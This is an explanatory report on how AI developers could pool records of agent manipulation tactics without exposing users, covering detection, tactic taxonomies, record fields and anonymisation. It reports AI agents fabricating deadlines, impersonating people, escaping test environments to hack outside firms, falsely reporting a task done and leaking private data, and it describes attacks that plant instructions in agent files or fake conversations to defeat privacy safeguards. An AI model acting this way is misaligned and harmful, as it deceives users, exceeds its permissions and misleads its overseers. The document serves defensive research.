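# Pooling evidence of agent manipulation tactics across AI developers without exposing users

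## What would be pooled, and why one developer's evidence is not enough

Pooling evidence of agent manipulation means that competing AI developers share what they learn about how their agents deceive and are deceived, in a store they can all consult. Banks share signs of fraud in a similar way, and security teams share signs of attacks. The difficulty with AI agents is that most of the evidence is in users' private sessions.

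A deployed agent is an AI system in real use that takes actions through tools, accounts or messages. It may book a flight, argue for a refund, write to strangers or hand part of a job to another agent. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, put the number of agent tools in circulation by early 2026 in the hundreds of thousands. Designers intended half of the downloaded agents for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

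Each session of such an agent leaves a trace, which is the log of its prompts, messages, tool calls and results. A manipulation tactic is a repeatable way of steering a person or an agent by deception, pressure or hidden influence, and an analyst can describe it without the details of any one case. Suppose a shopping agent tells its user that a price will expire in ten minutes, although the shop's page gave no deadline. The tactic is the invented deadline, and the shop, the price and the user are details of the case. The developer would give the pool a tactic record, which is a structured description of the invented deadline, instead of the trace.

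An incident is an event in which an agent's behaviour, or an attack on an agent, caused harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but failed or was stopped in time. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a mild near miss. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site and indicated that it might know something about an unsolved murder. The tip ended up as spam and never reached the police. If it had reached a detective, it would have wasted time on a homicide case.

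Near misses like this one are scarce in public records. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events from 2022 to 2026 and separates harm that a real party suffered from a capability that someone only demonstrated. Of the 202 records that concern attacks in the field or failures with no attacker, 179 involved real harm and only 23 did not. Victims and journalists write about damage, and often only the developer knows about an attempt that failed.

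### Who manipulates whom

An agent can manipulate its own user or someone its user deals with. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) lists guilt, fear of missing out and appeals for sympathy among the emotional tactics AI systems can use. It also cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, who gave conversational agents hidden objectives. The agents could steer people toward harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. A developer therefore has to compile its list of tactics from what its agents did, rather than from its instructions to the model.

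In other cases an outsider manipulates the agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that kept its standing instructions in a file that someone other than its owner could edit unnoticed. Under the altered instructions, the agent tried to shut down other agents, removed users from a chat server, sent unauthorised emails and passed on the corrupted file.

One agent can also manipulate another. In the same experiment, the compromised agent, Ash, sent another agent, Flux, a manipulative email meant to make it shut down, so a single incident spread from a human outsider through Ash to Flux. Other agents may be able to manipulate an agent more easily than people can. The survey *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reports that agents in multi-agent systems have carried out malicious commands from fellow agents that they would have rejected from humans.

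The direction of manipulation determines who holds the evidence and who can fix the fault. If an agent pressures its user, the developer has to change the agent. If an outsider tricks the agent, the remedy may be a filter on what the agent reads. If one agent manipulates another, both developers may have to act. Test suites do not cover these directions evenly. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that an attacker triggers every test case, whereas 92 of the registry's events had no adversary. A developer that relied on such a suite would learn little about the tricks its agent plays unprompted.

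### Why the evidence lies scattered

Developers have detailed logs, but only of their own systems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for AI insurance, contrasts these logs with academic and nonprofit trackers, which cover the whole field but depend on public information that is biased and short on detail. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that dramatic failures reach the public, but nobody aggregates the subtler ones that companies regularly discover internally.

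A tactic that each developer rarely sees may still be common across all of them. In an invented example, six developers each encounter a certain tactic once every two months on average, the cases arise independently, and analysts take notice when at least three turn up in the same month. Under a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, a given developer has about a 1.4 percent chance of reaching three cases in a month, and the chance that at least one of the six does so is about 8 percent. If the six pool their cases, they expect three a month, and the chance that the combined count reaches three is about 58 percent. This gain depends on all six recognising the tactic as the same one. Pooling also combines harmless lookalikes, so keeping the same threshold would produce more false alarms.

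Evidence about a single case can also be split between developers, because an agent from one developer may act on users of another. For example, a sales agent that runs on one company's model might write to a woman whose mail assistant runs on a rival's. The first company's trace shows what information the sales agent had when it wrote, while her reaction is in the second company's trace. Neither company can tell alone that a false statement led to a purchase. Often more than two parties are involved. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, points out that a deployed agent may combine a base model, plugins, user-specific memory and sub-agents from various contributors, and that another actor may control the logs that an investigator needs.

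Outsiders can look across developers without the developers' help, up to a point. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected more than 183,000 transcripts of AI sessions that people had posted on X. It identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that involved scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers did not intend, or related behaviour. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. According to one caption quoted in the paper, Anthropic's Opus lied to Google's Gemini, which was refusing to transcribe a video. The paper says that nobody monitors such incidents across all AI models.

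Their method works across companies, but it catches only what a user noticed and chose to post. That is a serious gap for manipulation, which works best on people who do not notice it. Public collections also draw heavily on a few sources. Among the registry's 336 records in which a generative system acted, 24 percent involved real harm, but when Kumar and colleagues removed the ten largest sources, the share rose to 40 percent. For this reason, they decline to estimate how often agents fail.

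### The trace exposes the user

Traces are the best evidence because manipulation often shows up as a difference between what an agent had found out and what it told the user. "This price expires tonight" is helpful unless the agent made it up, and only the tool result in the trace shows whether the shop's page gave that deadline. Traces also preserve the order of events, so an analyst can see whether the user hesitated and what the agent wrote next.

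The same log may contain the user's name, budget, illness or quarrel with a brother. Deleting the name does little to protect the user, because agents tend to apply pressure through personal details. If an agent exploits a user's bereavement, an accurate description of the tactic has to include the bereavement.

Jenkins and colleagues describe a paradox of traceability, in which the logging that makes an agent accountable can itself become surveillance. For example, people must be able to audit a medical agent, but its audit trail may contain intimate facts about patients. They hold that engineering alone cannot resolve the conflict, because somebody has to judge how much exposure to accept for the sake of accountability. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by contrast, calls anonymising and aggregating incident data "an eminently solvable engineering problem". That may be right for insurers,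 who can learn a good deal from the number and cost of failures. But a developer that wants to recognise a tactic needs to know how it unfolded, and those details contain the personal material. The blueprint also takes aviation's safety reporting system as a model, but people file those reports voluntarily, whereas the users who appear in agent traces have not chosen to report anything.

### Sharing, reporting and response

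*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum in May 2026, separates three activities that people often treat as one. Information sharing is a continuing two-way exchange of safety-relevant knowledge to prepare for future risks. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing an incident and recovering from it, done mostly by the affected developer.

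A developer that describes the invented deadline tactic to its rivals is sharing information. If users lose enough money to cross a legal threshold and the developer notifies the regulator, it is reporting an incident. If it switches off the shopping feature and contacts the users, it is responding to the incident. Pooling manipulation tactics is a form of information sharing, and it does not replace incident reporting or response.

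The Forum, whose member firms signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025, argues that near misses and early signals generally suit voluntary channels better than formal reports, and that overly broad reporting duties could discourage companies from sharing them. Its members have a stake in this argument because they would bear those duties. Still, the practical point seems sound for manipulation tactics. A single invented deadline would rarely do enough harm to meet any reporting threshold, but the same trick is worth knowing about when it appears in thousands of sessions at several companies.

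### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models and datasets, each company held only part of the evidence. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16, 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. They had left an isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability and gone looking for the test's solutions. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. According to Fortune (2026), the company apparently did not know that its agents had hacked an outside firm until Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and only then connected it with the intrusion into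 its own infrastructure.

Other developers then searched their records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three cases of unauthorised access to real organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not detected anything. In August, while assembling transcripts for the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. Meta disclosed a similar episode on August 5, and Google confirmed three on September 18. Ortutay reports that the testing firm Irregular ran the tests in Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's cases, and that its spokesperson traced Meta's episode to a test-environment issue Anthropic had already disclosed.

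Problems involving a common supplier surfaced at three developers over about seven weeks, largely because one disclosure prompted the next search. A pool might have shortened that interval, but it could not have helped during the months when nobody had noticed anything.

These events were mostly intrusions into computer systems, not manipulation, though a few involved deception, including the false police tip. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent under test that tried to deceive human software developers, and Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that agents in an outside evaluation impersonated members of its staff in October. The events were also easier to investigate than ordinary use because many arose in the developers' own tests. Anthropic's test systems had no access to customer data, so it could open its transcripts to METR without exposing customers. Evidence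 of manipulation in deployment will seldom be as easy to share.

The run of disclosures showed how much information stays inside companies. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes from internal testing and real use, most of them not known to have caused harm. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the figure does not measure everyday risk, but it is far larger than the 23 harmless cases in the public registry. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

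Proposals for exchange followed quickly, including the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which Muncaster (2026) covered in August in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. In *AI Security Priorities*, a July study by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts had already ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among the field's priorities and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Gekker and two co-authors work at Irregular.

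### Older experience with pooling

Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) are membership organizations through which firms in the same sector exchange security warnings. Fraud-data consortia let competing banks or merchants share signs of fraud, which, like manipulation, often relies on deception. Competition law limits what rivals may tell one another and what they may agree to do about it. Privacy-preserving computation methods let several parties compute a joint result, such as a total, without showing each other their data.

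## Recognising a manipulation tactic and recording it

Before a developer can contribute to a pool, it has to turn a suspicious session into a tactic record. A detector or a complaint flags the session. A reviewer then reads the trace to confirm what happened, rules out ordinary persuasion and plain error, names the tactic and fills in the record. The following case is invented, and later sections return to it.

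The manager of a small veterinary clinic asks a purchasing agent to find an X-ray machine. The agent reads a supplier's quotation for £18,400, which gives no expiry date, and prepares the order. The manager says she would rather wait until Monday, when her business partner returns from sick leave. The agent says the quotation expires at six that evening, and she approves the payment. Her bank holds first payments to a new payee for a day. The next morning she telephones the supplier, learns that the price has no deadline, and cancels. No money has left the account, so the event is a near miss.

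### Flagging the session

The manager may think the agent got a date wrong, so she has no particular reason to complain to its developer. The developer will probably have to find the session with a detector, a program that scores sessions for signs of a tactic. Even a very good detector works less well when the tactic is rare.

Suppose 1 session in 100,000 contains an invented deadline. The detector catches 99 percent of these and misfires on 1 in 1,000 of the others. Out of ten million sessions, 100 contain the tactic and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 sessions that do not contain it. The share of flags that are real is therefore

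99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0098,

or just under 1 percent. At five minutes a flag, reviewers would spend about 840 hours on the pile. They would also open some 10,000 private sessions in which no agent had invented a deadline, so false alarms cost users privacy as well as costing the developer time.

Raising the catch rate from 99 to 100 percent would hardly help, because it adds only one true case. Reducing false alarms would help far more. If the detector misfired on only 1 in 100,000 harmless sessions, about half of its flags would be real. A second check on the flagged sessions can also reduce false alarms. With the same error rates as the first, it would leave about 98 real cases and 10 false ones, provided the two checks err independently. Two programs that look for the same signs in the same text will tend to misfire together, so the second should use different evidence. For the invented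 deadline, one program could look for time pressure in the agent's messages, and another could compare the stated deadline with the tool results. The comparison would rule out most genuine deadlines.

The same detector would do much better on a common tactic. If the tactic appeared in 1 session in 1,000, about half the detector's flags would be real without any second check. Rare tactics therefore take the most work to confirm, and they are also the ones for which developers most need one another's evidence. A good record from one developer could reduce that work for the rest, since they could search for a specific pattern instead of for pressure in general.

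### Persuasion, manipulation or error

A reviewer should read the tool results before the agent's own account. Jenkins and colleagues warn that a human supervisor may see only an agent's final output, even though the relevant events happened earlier, in a tool call or a delegated task. They also warn that a confident narrative from the agent encourages people to trust it. In the clinic's case, the reviewer should read the supplier's quotation before the agent's message about it.

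Pressure alone does not make a message manipulative, since a real deadline would have hurried the manager just as much. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes persuasion as influence that can work through reasons a person can consciously evaluate, and manipulation as influence that often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses.

Manipulation is harder to recognise when the agent says nothing false. For example, an agent may praise the manager's judgement truthfully, but only when she leans towards buying. A reviewer can ask whether the message would still have moved her if she had known why the agent sent it. An invented deadline fails this test, unlike a genuine one. Well-timed praise probably fails too, but sensible reviewers will disagree. Jenkins and colleagues count manipulation and sycophancy among the harmful deviations for which organisations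 need explicit criteria, because without such criteria nobody can identify a deviation or assign fault. Developers that want to compare records would also need to agree on the same written criteria.

Error is harder to exclude, because agents make many false statements that serve no purpose. In one trial in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its local mail setup and reported the secret deleted. Ash's owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. The report was false and could have misled people, but it steered nobody towards any evident goal, so a developer should log it as a fault rather than add it to a pool of manipulation tactics.

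The purchasing agent might likewise have misread a date. A single trace is often not enough to tell, but the developer can rerun the session from just before the false statement, using the logged tool results. Suppose it makes 100 runs in which a simulated manager hesitates and 100 in which she raises no objection. If the agent invents a deadline in 31 of the runs with hesitation and 2 of those without, misreading is a poor explanation, since the quotation was identical in every run. These results would show that the steering is repeatable, which is enough for a tactic record even if the developer cannot prove that the model intended anything.

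Some models also write out their reasoning before they reply. If a model wrote that the user is wavering and needs a push, that would be strong evidence of manipulation. But the written reasoning may leave out what shaped the reply, so the lack of such a line is only weak evidence that the model did not manipulate the user.

### Naming the tactic

Developers can match their records only if they use the same name for the same tactic. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 manipulation strategies and tests how much AI models use them. Six distort information, through means such as fabrication, faked authority and "perspectival subversion", in which the model blames the user's sensitivity or selfishness for a problem that lies elsewhere. Five work on the user's emotions, through means such as flattery, emotional blackmail and encouraging dependency. The other four are strategic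 feints, such as bluffing or posing as neutral while pushing a conclusion.

The clinic's case fits the emotional strategy that Yue and colleagues call False Urgency, which covers groundless alarm about time limits, scarcity or missed opportunities. It also fits Fabrication, since the agent made up a fact. If one developer files such cases under urgency and another under fabrication, the pool will show two rare tactics instead of a single, more common tactic. Developers could choose the main label by what influenced the target, which here was the urgency, and list any others after it. They should also add a sentence in plain words so that a reader can spot matches that the labels don't show.

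To test the list, Yue and colleagues ran 13 models through 1,000 scenarios on topics such as purchases, life plans and emotional support. They gave each model a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, then had it talk for four turns with GPT-4o, which played the user. GPT-4o also scored each strategy from 0 to 10. Only Gemini-3.1-pro, Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had average totals above 30 out of 150. No model doubled down after a correction or flatly denied the user's facts in any of the 13,000 dialogues.

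The set-up explains part of these results. The prompt forbade the models to mention their hidden goal, and hiding a goal is already part of tactical deception and feigned neutrality, two of the three highest-scoring strategies. The judge was instructed to score even one superfluous sentence of empathy and to be slow to award a zero. The scores can therefore be used to compare models under the same pressure, but not to estimate how often agents manipulate people in ordinary use.

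False Urgency averaged less than one point. Where it scored higher, the simulated user resisted less, with a correlation of −0.59. It may be an uncommon but effective strategy, but the evidence is weak because the same judge scored both the manipulation and the resistance, and the simulated user had been told to waver 30 to 60 percent of the time when the assistant touched on a weakness.

Human labellers agreed only loosely with the judge. Fourteen annotators, working in pairs, scored 1,680 of the dialogues. Some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120, while the judge's mostly stayed between 20 and 40. After Yue and colleagues put all the scores on a common scale, the correlation between people and judge was 0.459, which they regard as strong support for the judge. This shows that people and judge respond to something in common, but they share only about 21 percent of the variation in total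 scores, so the judge's score would be a poor basis for deciding what happened in any one session.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* took its labels from PUPPET, a taxonomy by Shen and colleagues with 17 tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. (DISARM here is a chat interface that warns users about manipulation, unrelated to the DISARM framework that analysts use to describe disinformation campaigns.) PUPPET lists five hidden incentives separately from the tactics. That separation makes it better suited to a shared record than the CogManip list, because several agents may use one tactic for different ends, and an analyst may know how an agent applied pressure without knowing why.

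The experiment tested whether such labels protect people. In it, 488 participants sought advice from an agent with a harmful hidden objective, and 238 of them saw the agent's manipulative replies labelled and explained. This group's beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the agent's objective than the other participants' beliefs did. This group had also received a general notice that the agent could be manipulative, so the reduction cannot be attributed to the specific labels alone.

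The labels in the experiment were reliable because the agent supplied them. It had to choose at most one tactic before each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. Smith and her co-authors had first tried to label replies from the conversation alone. Two of them independently annotated 100 replies and reached a kappa between 0.352 and 0.486, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model used as a classifier reached only 0.010 to 0.106 against the two humans, and the team abandoned it. These figures suggest that the 99 percent in the calculation above is optimistic, although kappa is not a catch rate.

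A developer has one advantage over those annotators because its traces contain tool results and often the agent's instructions, but a deployed agent does not state its tactic in advance. Developers should expect to agree more often on whether a deadline was false than on what to call the pressure it created. They should have two reviewers name the tactic independently before comparing notes.

### Filling in the record

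A record needs enough detail for a stranger at another company to recognise the tactic. Seven fields cover the clinic's case.

| Field | Entry for the invented case |
|---|---|
| Target | The agent's own user, with authority to approve a payment |
| Means of influence | The agent states an expiry time that no source in the session gives, after the user asks to wait. Main label: false urgency. Also: fabrication |
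| Aim | Immediate approval of a purchase the user wanted to postpone |
| Setting and tools | Business purchasing; web browsing and a payment tool that needs the user's approval; standing instruction to complete orders promptly |
| Outcome | Near miss. The user approved, but cancelled before any money left the account |
| Confidence | High that the deadline was false: two reviewers found no source. High that it was not a misreading: 31 of 100 reruns with hesitation, 2 of 100 without |
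| Defence that worked | The bank's one-day hold, which gave the user time to telephone the supplier. The approval step did not stop the payment |

The target field records whether the agent tried to influence its user, a third party or another agent. In the aim field, the reviewer enters the result that the influence served, as far as the trace shows it, so nobody has to guess at a motive. The outcome field records what the target did separately from any harm that followed. In this case the manipulation succeeded completely but the harm did not occur, so recording only "failed" would falsely reassure other developers.

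The setting should include the kind of instruction the agent was given, because instructions can change which tactics a model uses. Yue and colleagues reran their scenarios with DeepSeek-V3.2 under two extra sets of instructions. When they told it to put objectivity and the user's autonomy first, its average score for encouraging dependency fell by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail fell by 1.03. When they told it to pursue a particular outcome, the two scores rose by 0.70 and 0.36. With GPT-5.4, neither set made much difference to the simulated user's resistance. A company that deploys the purchasing agent with a standing instruction to finish quickly may therefore see invented deadlines that another customer of the same developer never sees.

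A reviewer may be sure that a statement was false but unsure whether it was manipulative, so the record needs a separate confidence judgement for each. Giving the reasons for each judgement is more useful than writing only "high" or "medium", because companies will not all mean the same thing by those words.

The last field can also record defences that failed. Approval steps are a common safeguard for agents that spend money, and in this case the agent used the approval step to achieve its goal. Another developer might learn more from this failure than from the bank's delay, which the developer cannot control.

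The record omits the clinic, the supplier, the price and the partner's illness, but properly removing personal details takes more than leaving out the obvious ones.

### What researchers have observed

The largest count so far comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-style platform where AI agents post and reply to one another. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) covers 228,684 posts made by about 39,500 accounts between January 28 and February 13, 2026. A language model classed 41,793 of the posts (18.28 percent) as harmful and the rest as benign, then divided the harmful ones into toxic, manipulative and malicious.

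That percentage covers more than manipulation. It includes toxic posts, such as insults and harassment, which made up 3.7 percent of the total, and malicious ones, such as scams and attempts to steal passwords, which made up 1.48 percent. Another 0.22 percent received no specific label. The manipulative class accounted for 12.88 percent, but 10a Labs caution that this class, which included fear appeals, demands for obedience and anti-human rhetoric, may capture too much. When their experts checked about 400 posts, they disagreed with the model most often over this class. The figure also misses some manipulation, because a post that fitted several classes went into the most severe one. A scam that relied on false urgency, for example, would have counted only as malicious.

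The posts are a poor sample of agent behaviour too. People can post through agent accounts, and outside investigators have found a lot of human writing on the platform. Two spam campaigns, probably run by a single operator, produced 7,179 posts on January 31, 4,999 of them in one minute. If the model classed all of these as harmful, removing them would lower the overall share of harmful posts from 18.28 to about 15.6 percent. The study's figures describe what agents on one lightly moderated site were exposed to over seventeen days. The study did not measure whether any agent acted on what it read.

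Individual posts are more useful to a pool than the total. One, headed "URGENT: Execute these 3 upvotes right now", tried to make agents carry out the order with their account credentials. It used the same tactic as in the clinic's case, but targeted agents.

*Agents of Chaos* shows what such pressure can achieve. It describes eleven cases from two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break agents that had email accounts, file storage and other tools. In one case, a researcher who was not the owner of an agent called Ash accused it of a breach of privacy, and Ash apologised. He then said that time was running out and asked for a list of emails to speed things up. Ash gave him 124 records, most of them unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine emails. A tactic record for this case would have to keep the order of events, because the accusation may have made Ash readier to comply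 with the urgent request.

In another case, an agent called Jarvis refused a direct request for a social security number contained in an email. A researcher citing an invented project and an approaching deadline then asked for a list of recent emails, and then for their contents. Jarvis supplied the contents, including the social security number and a bank account number. The indirect request may have mattered more than the deadline, but the case does not separate their effects. The team wanted to show that such failures can happen and did not try to estimate how often they do. The paper also covers attempts that the agents resisted, which are useful for the defence field.

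Agents have also deceived people outside the tests they were taking part in. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined 122 test runs and found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope in 10 of them. Of these actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026), AISI said that models from two leading firms had adopted fake identities on their own initiative. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent between July 25 and 28, rather than being separate incidents. A developer could enter them in a pool as 19 events, 10 runs or a handful of behaviours. Each record therefore has to state which unit it uses before anyone can add up totals across companies.

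In October, agents impersonated staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. This was one of three events during an alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. Agents also probed Epoch's website for weaknesses, but accessed no private data. A record would list the false identity under means of influence and the lack of access under outcome. Epoch would find it harder to fill in the aim, because only whoever ran the agents would have the traces.

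## Removing users from the record before it leaves the developer

The seven-field record of the clinic's case leaves out the supplier and the price, but a stranger at another company may want an example to make sense of it. A helpful reviewer might attach this one:

> On Thursday, March 12, at 4.40 p.m., the manager of a two-vet practice asked the agent to order an X-ray machine for £18,400. She said she'd "sooner sit tight till Monday", when her business partner would be back from sick leave. The agent told her the quote expired at six. She approved the payment, but her bank held it for a day, and she cancelled it after phoning the supplier the next morning.

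The example names nobody, but several people could recognise the manager from it. The supplier issued one quotation for that amount and took one call about it the next morning. The bank can look up the payment it held, and the manager's staff know who was off sick. If the supplier's sales agent runs on a rival developer's model, the rival's logs may contain the other half of the transaction. Members of a pool may therefore be better able than most strangers to identify the people in a shared example. The example also reveals that the business partner, who never used the agent, was ill.

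Details that are harmless alone can identify someone in combination. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gives an example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. Writing style can also identify a person, because anyone with other samples of her writing can compare the phrasing, spelling and punctuation.

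Repairing the example means making each of these details more general, and each repair costs other developers something.

| Detail in the example | Who could use it | Repaired entry | What another developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, March 12, 4.40 p.m. | Supplier, bank | First half of 2026 | A possible link to a model update that week |
| Two-vet practice, X-ray machine, £18,400 | Supplier, other local vets | A costly purchase by a business | Whether the agent presses harder over certain goods or sums |
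| "Sooner sit tight till Monday" | Anyone who knows how she writes | The user asked to wait | The wording that preceded the pressure |
| Partner on sick leave | Staff, clients | A colleague was unavailable | Whether the illness helped to trigger the tactic |
| One-day hold, then a telephone call | Supplier, bank | A payment delay gave the user time to check | How long a delay needs to be |

The repaired example would read:

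> In the first half of 2026, a business user asked a purchasing agent to postpone a costly order because a colleague was unavailable. The agent had read a quotation with no expiry date but told the user the price would expire within hours. The user approved the payment. A payment delay then gave the user time to check and cancel.

The results of the 200 reruns can stay in the record because they describe the agent's behaviour, but the transcripts have to stay with the developer because each one begins with the manager's session.

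### Redaction and rewriting

Automatic redaction is the easiest way to remove personal details. A program searches the text for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers and replaces them with placeholders. A program that looked only for those two patterns would remove nothing from the reviewer's first example.

In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented identifiers in 3,000 artificial conversations, grouped the conversations by topic and summarized each group. When the summaries quoted from the conversations, identifiers leaked from 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Redacting the summaries and withholding groups of fewer than 25 conversations stopped the leaks, but the redaction program already had patterns for the planted strings. Mehta acknowledges that such programs miss descriptive identifiers, like the descriptions that identified the clinic's manager.

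A language model can go further and rewrite the whole session as a general description. Anthropic's Clio, a system for studying how people use its assistant Claude, starts this way. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) had a model rate 5,000 conversations for privacy and found private information in about 10 percent. After a model summarised each conversation, with instructions to omit private details, the share fell to about 1.5 percent. At that rate, a million sessions would still yield about 15,000 summaries with private information.

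Rewriting works less well on sensitive material. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) ran a local copy of Clio on 100 invented medical conversations. With Claude models, the summaries kept the disease in 49 percent of cases and the person's age in 22 percent. With three other model families, the summaries kept the disease in 39 to 73 percent of cases.

The two results differ partly because Tamkin and colleagues accepted a summary if it could fit a few thousand people, and a summary that mentions a disease but not the person's name often can. They also used ordinary conversations, whereas a pool of manipulation tactics would draw heavily on sessions in which an agent exploited something personal. The medical results are therefore probably the better guide.

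### Clustering many sessions

After summarising each conversation, Clio groups similar ones so that analysts see only a description of each group. It converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then uses these numbers to sort the summaries into clusters. It drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations. A model then writes a title and short description for each remaining cluster, and another model removes any description that contains private information. Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy for analysts to browse. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

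In their privacy test, the auditing model scored almost all the final descriptions 5 out of 5, the best score, and none below 4. They had checked this auditor on 1,237 examples, and it classified 98 percent correctly. But they had made the private examples by inserting fictional personal details into harmless descriptions, so the check is good evidence that the auditor notices a planted name or address, and weaker evidence that it notices ordinary facts that together could identify someone.

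Tamkin and colleagues mainly grouped conversations by what the user asked for, but a pool would need to group them by what the agent did. Clio, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights, can also group them that way. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), a researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation in a sample, and the system groups or counts the answers. A developer could ask what reason the agent gave for acting quickly, and whether any source in the session supported it.

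Anthropic warns that if a question presumes a problem, Claude will find one, however small, in every conversation. The company recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". Without that option, a developer could report manipulation that never happened.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have described similar systems. According to Annamalai and colleagues, all three first remove personal details. OpenAI's system then sorts conversations under fixed labels, and the company publishes only results that combine data from 100 users. Fixed labels are unlikely to reveal personal details that the first step missed, so they suit counts of known tactics. However, they cannot describe a tactic that nobody has named.

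### Minimum counts and planted sessions

A minimum count holds a pattern back until enough distinct users have encountered it. In Mehta's test, a minimum of 25 conversations reduced the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The delay is longer for rare tactics. A developer that encounters a tactic once every two months would need more than four years to reach 25 users. Six such developers together would need about eight months, so it helps to combine counts before applying the minimum.

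Readers can sometimes work out a number that a developer has withheld. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, a cluster of 100 conversations shows low frustration in 70 percent and medium in 29 percent, so the remaining conversation must have been high. Even in a large group, if all the members share a sensitive fact, anyone who knows that a person belongs to the group can learn that fact about them.

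An outsider can get around a minimum cluster size by planting fake conversations. In Annamalai and colleagues' attack, the attacker knows a target's age, gender and one symptom. If the minimum is 50, the attacker submits 49 fake conversations about a similar patient, so the cluster reaches the minimum only if the target's conversation joins it. Instructions inside the fakes get one model to keep their text intact and another to put the target's disease in the cluster description. The attacker then reads the disease in the published output.

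Annamalai and colleagues tried this attack on 100 invented targets, each hidden among 1,000 other conversations. When the attacker guessed only if a summary matched the target, the attack named a disease for 17 targets with Claude models, all correctly, and for 65 with Qwen models, with one error. With 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it still succeeded against 2 percent of targets with Claude models. Clio's auditing model flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which a version of the attack had extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them the highest privacy score.

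Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It publishes a study's sampling dates only afterwards, and the fakes would have to be randomly selected from a very large volume of traffic and then pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance.

Anthropic's defence is reasonable for occasional studies, but it would protect a pool less well. Developers would look for known tactics all the time, so an attacker would not have to guess when they were looking. Also, when an outsider has attacked an agent, the trace already contains hostile instructions that the summarising model has to read.

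### Human review

Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before sending any to outside researchers. In a pilot with teams at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR, they redacted or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the clusters, partly to protect privacy and partly to withhold descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards. Those descriptions are the kind of detail another developer's security team would most want.

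Someone who has read the trace cannot easily judge whether a record is anonymous, because every detail already seems familiar. A second reviewer who has seen only the record should try to identify the person using a search engine and an AI model. Anthropic arranged a similar test with privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. They identified no users, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project from its distinctive wording. As a result, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum counts substantially. In a tactic record, the reviewer should check the setting field most closely, because describing an unusual tool could identify the one small company that uses it.

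The EDPB offers another check that works well for summaries. The developer produces the summary twice, once with a person's data and once without. If a reader can infer something about the clinic's manager only from the first version, that version still depends on her data.

### What European law requires

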